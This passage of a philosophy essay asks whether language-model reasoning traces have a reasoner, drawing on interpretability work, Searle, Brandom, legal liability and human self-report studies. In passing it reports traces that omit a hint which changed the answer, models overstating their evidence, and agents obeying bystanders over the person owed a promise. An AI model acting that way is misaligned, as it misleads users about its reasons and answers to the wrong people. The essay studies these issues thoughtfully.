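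Herrmann and colleagues looked for something like characters inside single traces. They defined eight "personas", including an interpreter who restates the problem, a planner, a verifier and an arbiter who settles on an answer. For each persona, they took the difference between a model's average activations under instructions that encouraged the behavior and under instructions that discouraged it. This gave them a direction to look for in the activations as the model wrote.

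The interpreter direction was strongest at the start of a trace and the arbiter direction at the end. But the eight directions didn't clearly predict correct answers better than random directions did. When the researchers strengthened or weakened certain directions at particular points in the trace, three of the four models became slightly more accurate, while the fourth's accuracy fell from 53.0% to 38.5%. The researchers say they aren't claiming the model contains separate agents or voices, and their personas are closer to phases of work than to people.

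The fictional detective remains a problem for the character account. In 1842, Edgar Allan Poe began publishing a story in which his detective, Dupin, investigates a murder in Paris. Poe based it closely on the real and unsolved death of Mary Rogers in New York, so Dupin's arguments were about a real case and readers could ask whether they were any good. But Dupin exists only in the story, so any real inference about Mary Rogers was Poe's.

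If the Assistant is like Dupin, its inference about the parcel is also only part of a story. But Poe worked out Dupin's conclusions and gave them to him, and no person did that for the Assistant. So either the model did what Poe did, which makes the model the reasoner again, or a process produced the conclusion without an author.

### The process

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, Kempt and Lavie focus on what reasoning models do. The models imitate people who think out loud, test their steps and correct themselves. Kempt and Lavie count this imitation as reasoning because it solves problems and produces new information, and they consider understanding useful but optional. They compare it to how children learn to reason by copying others before they grasp the principles.

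The philosopher John Searle objected to this kind of argument in 1980. He argued that a computer simulation of a storm makes nobody wet, so we have no reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything.

Whether a simulation of something is the real thing depends on what is being simulated. Simulated rain isn't rain, because rain has to be made of water, but a sum or a chess move can be the same in any material. A simulated calculator's answer of 56 for 7 × 8 is as good as a real calculator's, and a simulated chess player can win a real game. The same is true of the products of reasoning, since an argument is no less valid because a simulation produced it.

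But the simulated chess player can win without hoping to win, so Searle's objection leaves open whether inferring is more like making a move or more like hoping. If inferring only requires getting from premises to a conclusion in the right way, a good enough simulation would infer. But if it also requires a conscious grasp of why the conclusion follows, a simulation could get every answer right and still not infer.

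Kempt and Lavie's account has a different weakness. The maze models that learned from swapped traces imitated a search well, but their answers didn't come from it. Imitated steps should count as reasoning only if they help produce the answer. With that condition added, their account fits the subjectless-inference version quite well. However, Kempt and Lavie describe reasoning as solving problems through "one's own intellectual capacity", which suggests that the capacity belongs to someone.

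### Who is bound when a trace contradicts itself?

Brandom identifies reasoners by what they are responsible for, not by looking at processes. He credits Kant with the idea that judging differs from other events because someone is *responsible* for a judgment. An iron pipe that rusts in the rain in a sense sorts its surroundings into wet and dry, but it doesn't judge that it is raining. Someone who makes that judgment takes on a commitment, and ought to have reasons for it, accept what follows from it and give up anything incompatible with it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives the example that anyone who says Paris is the capital of France is also committed to Paris being a city.

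Commitments constrain only the person who has them. If you say that an animal is a fox, you can't also say that it is a rabbit, but somebody else can. Brandom therefore reads Kant's "I think", which can accompany any judgment, as marking who is responsible for the judgment.

A trace might contain the sentence "The parcel was sent on Monday" and, ten lines later, "The parcel was not sent on Monday." If one person had written both, they would have to withdraw one, but if two people had written one each, they would just disagree. So to know whether anything has gone wrong in the trace, we need to know whether the sentences have the same owner.

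Some contradictions are harmless. The first sentence may be an assumption that the trace tests and rejects, or a mistake that it corrects after "wait". In other cases, each candidate for the owner has drawbacks:

- **The model** may be writing thousands of traces at once, and another of them may give a different day for the same parcel. If all of these sentences committed the model, it would contradict itself constantly.
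- **The character** in this conversation is a better fit, because a customer who notices a contradiction will quote the Assistant's earlier words back to it. But the Assistant can't refund the postage.
- **The company** can refund the postage. It's reasonable to hold it to the final answer, but hardly to a discarded sentence in a trace that it never meant anyone to see.

Lawyers face a similar difficulty. *How to Count AIs*, an article about legal liability, points out that when an AI system causes harm, a court first has to establish which AI did it. That is hard because systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and a "single" agent often consists of several instances running on different models.

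Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied Brandom's standard to a short conversation with Claude Sonnet. Asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, the model recommended regulating them instead, partly because such companions can provide "genuine comfort". Muhammad then asked it to reconsider the question in harsher terms, such as "commodification of intimacy". It accepted the terms but kept its conclusion. Muhammad next asked it to suppose that long-term studies had found that AI companions worsen mental health. The model replied that this would conflict with its earlier claims and make a ban "more defensible", but it never said that the claim about comfort was false.

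Muhammad concludes that the model could describe what a revision would involve without taking responsibility for one. Three prompts are limited evidence for that conclusion. The studies were also only stipulated, so a careful person might have answered in the same hypothetical way. Muhammad considers the objection that people hedge too, and replies that people belong to a practice in which others can remind them of what they said and hold them to it later. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes a similar distinction between models, which produce candidate moves in the game of giving reasons, and people, who decide what those moves are worth.

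A model might be able to take part in such a practice if it kept better track of its commitments. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests AI agents in a simulated workplace. If an agent has promised Ana a report, only Ana can release it from the promise. Smaller models tended to keep a promise even after the right person released them from it. Larger models, and models that wrote a trace first, dropped a promise when anyone told them to. Nearly all of them took a promise up again when a bystander told them to. Telling the models the rule corrected their tendency to defer to the wrong people. An agent could also keep its own ledger of which promises still hold.

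Engineers can therefore make models better at tracking commitments, but tracking a commitment does not bind a model to it, just as a diary that lists its owner's promises is not itself obliged to keep them.

### Relying on an answer

In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that someone can make an assertion only if they are open to sanction by those they deal with. They also point out that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy. On that view, when the delivery company's chatbot writes that a parcel was not sent on Monday, the company rather than the chatbot may have told the customer so.

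A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

That decision is consistent with the no-reasoner view but doesn't depend on it. A company is also responsible for what its trainees tell customers, even though trainees can reason. It can't escape responsibility by showing that its chatbot reasoned badly on its own.

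The view matters more for how we should trust an answer. When a friend says that a parcel was definitely not sent on Monday, we rely partly on their honesty and their willingness to defend the claim. If no one reasoned, a confident "definitely" in a model's answer is not anyone's assurance. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) warns that when a model overstates its evidence, readers may use the overstatement as a premise in their own reasoning, though nobody will ever have to answer for it.

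The no-reasoner view doesn't imply that a model's answers are unreliable. We can rely on a model as we rely on a thermometer, because it has usually been right, or we can check the premises and steps ourselves. Muhammad recommends using models' explanations to support important decisions while leaving responsibility with people who can be bound by what they say. Someone who thinks models reason could accept the same advice, as long as models can't be bound in that way.

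### What would the same arguments show about people?

The psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution is to tie a weight to a cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and made a cord swing, as if by accident. Many soon found the solution, but most didn't mention the hint when explaining how they had thought of it. One participant, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging through trees.

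Nisbett and Wilson, who discussed this experiment in their 1977 paper, argued that people often explain their behavior by giving a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, instead of observing the real one. This resembles cases in which a hint changes a model's answer but isn't mentioned in the trace. Yet nobody concludes that the professor didn't solve the problem.

The example suggests a general objection to the no-reasoner view:

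1. If a ground for denying that anyone reasons in a trace is good, it is equally good wherever else it applies.
2. The ground also applies to people.
3. People reason.
4. So the ground is not a good one.

Whether this works depends on the ground, because (2) is true of some and false of others:

| Ground for denying that anyone reasons | Would it rule out people too? |
|---|---|
| The parts of the system don't infer | Yes, because single neurons don't infer either |
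| The trace misreports what led to the answer | Yes, because people misreport their reasons |
| The system makes mistakes when a problem's content changes | Yes, because people do too |
| There is no lasting self behind the thoughts | Yes, if Hume or Vasubandhu is right about people |
| Nothing takes the premises to support the conclusion | Not most adults, but probably toddlers |
| There is no intention to communicate | No |
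| There are no commitments kept over time | Not most people, but perhaps some with severe amnesia |
| There is no body or history of the right kind | No |

The third ground may be weaker than it looks. Millière and Buckner note that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and find a logic puzzle about underage drinkers easier than the same puzzle about letters and numbers. Language models show the same pattern.

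Defenders of the no-reasoner view can fairly reply that we don't need neurons to infer, because we already know there is a person whose neurons they are. With a model, whether there is a reasoner is what's in dispute. So the comparison with neurons defeats the argument that a model doesn't infer because its parts don't, but it doesn't show that the model infers. The comparison with Maier's participants is limited too. The professor gave an explanation after solving the problem, and no one thinks the explanation was the reasoning. If a model is like the professor, it may have reasoned in its activations and written a trace that was little more than a plausible story.

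Nearly all humans still count as reasoners on the last three grounds, so a defender who relies on those grounds can escape the objection. But the defender then has to explain what those grounds have to do with inferring.

An intention to communicate seems to matter more for telling someone something than for drawing a conclusion. The customer at the doormat doesn't intend to tell anyone anything when working out that the parcel was not sent on Monday. If a trace was written without that intention, it might not be addressed to us, but the model could still have drawn a conclusion.

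Commitments over time raise a similar problem. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could hardly form any new lasting memories. He couldn't reliably keep a promise he had made that morning. But he could hold a conversation and do crosswords, and working out a crossword clue takes inference. Brandom could answer that other people could still remind Molaison of what he had said, and that he had been part of their practice since childhood. In that case, a model lacks membership in the practice, and a better memory wouldn't supply it.

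Davidson argued that meaning and thought depend on history. He imagined that lightning kills him in a swamp and, by pure chance, turns a dead tree into an exact copy of him. This "Swampman" walks home and seems to greet Davidson's friends. Davidson held that it wouldn't mean anything by "house", because it had never learned the word from houses, and that it wouldn't have any thoughts. Requiring a history excludes Swampman but no actual person. Language models aren't much like Swampman, though, because they have a history of learning words such as "parcel" from millions of sentences by people who had sent and received parcels. A defender of the no-reasoner view has to explain why that is the wrong kind of history, which leads back to the arguments about reference and intention.

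Having a body may help someone to have thoughts about parcels, and it gives them something to lose. A customer who draws the wrong conclusion may wait at home all day for nothing, while the model loses nothing. This is a good reason to deny that a model can be sanctioned as a customer or a company can, but a weaker reason to deny that it can apply modus tollens, since the customer's conclusion would follow from the same premises even if they didn't care about the parcel.

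A defender could also reject (3) and say that people don't reason either, because there are no selves to do it. That is consistent, but it removes the contrast between people and language models that made the no-reasoner view interesting. Even then, some customers would connect the rule with the empty doormat and others wouldn't, and we could ask whether traces differ in the same way.
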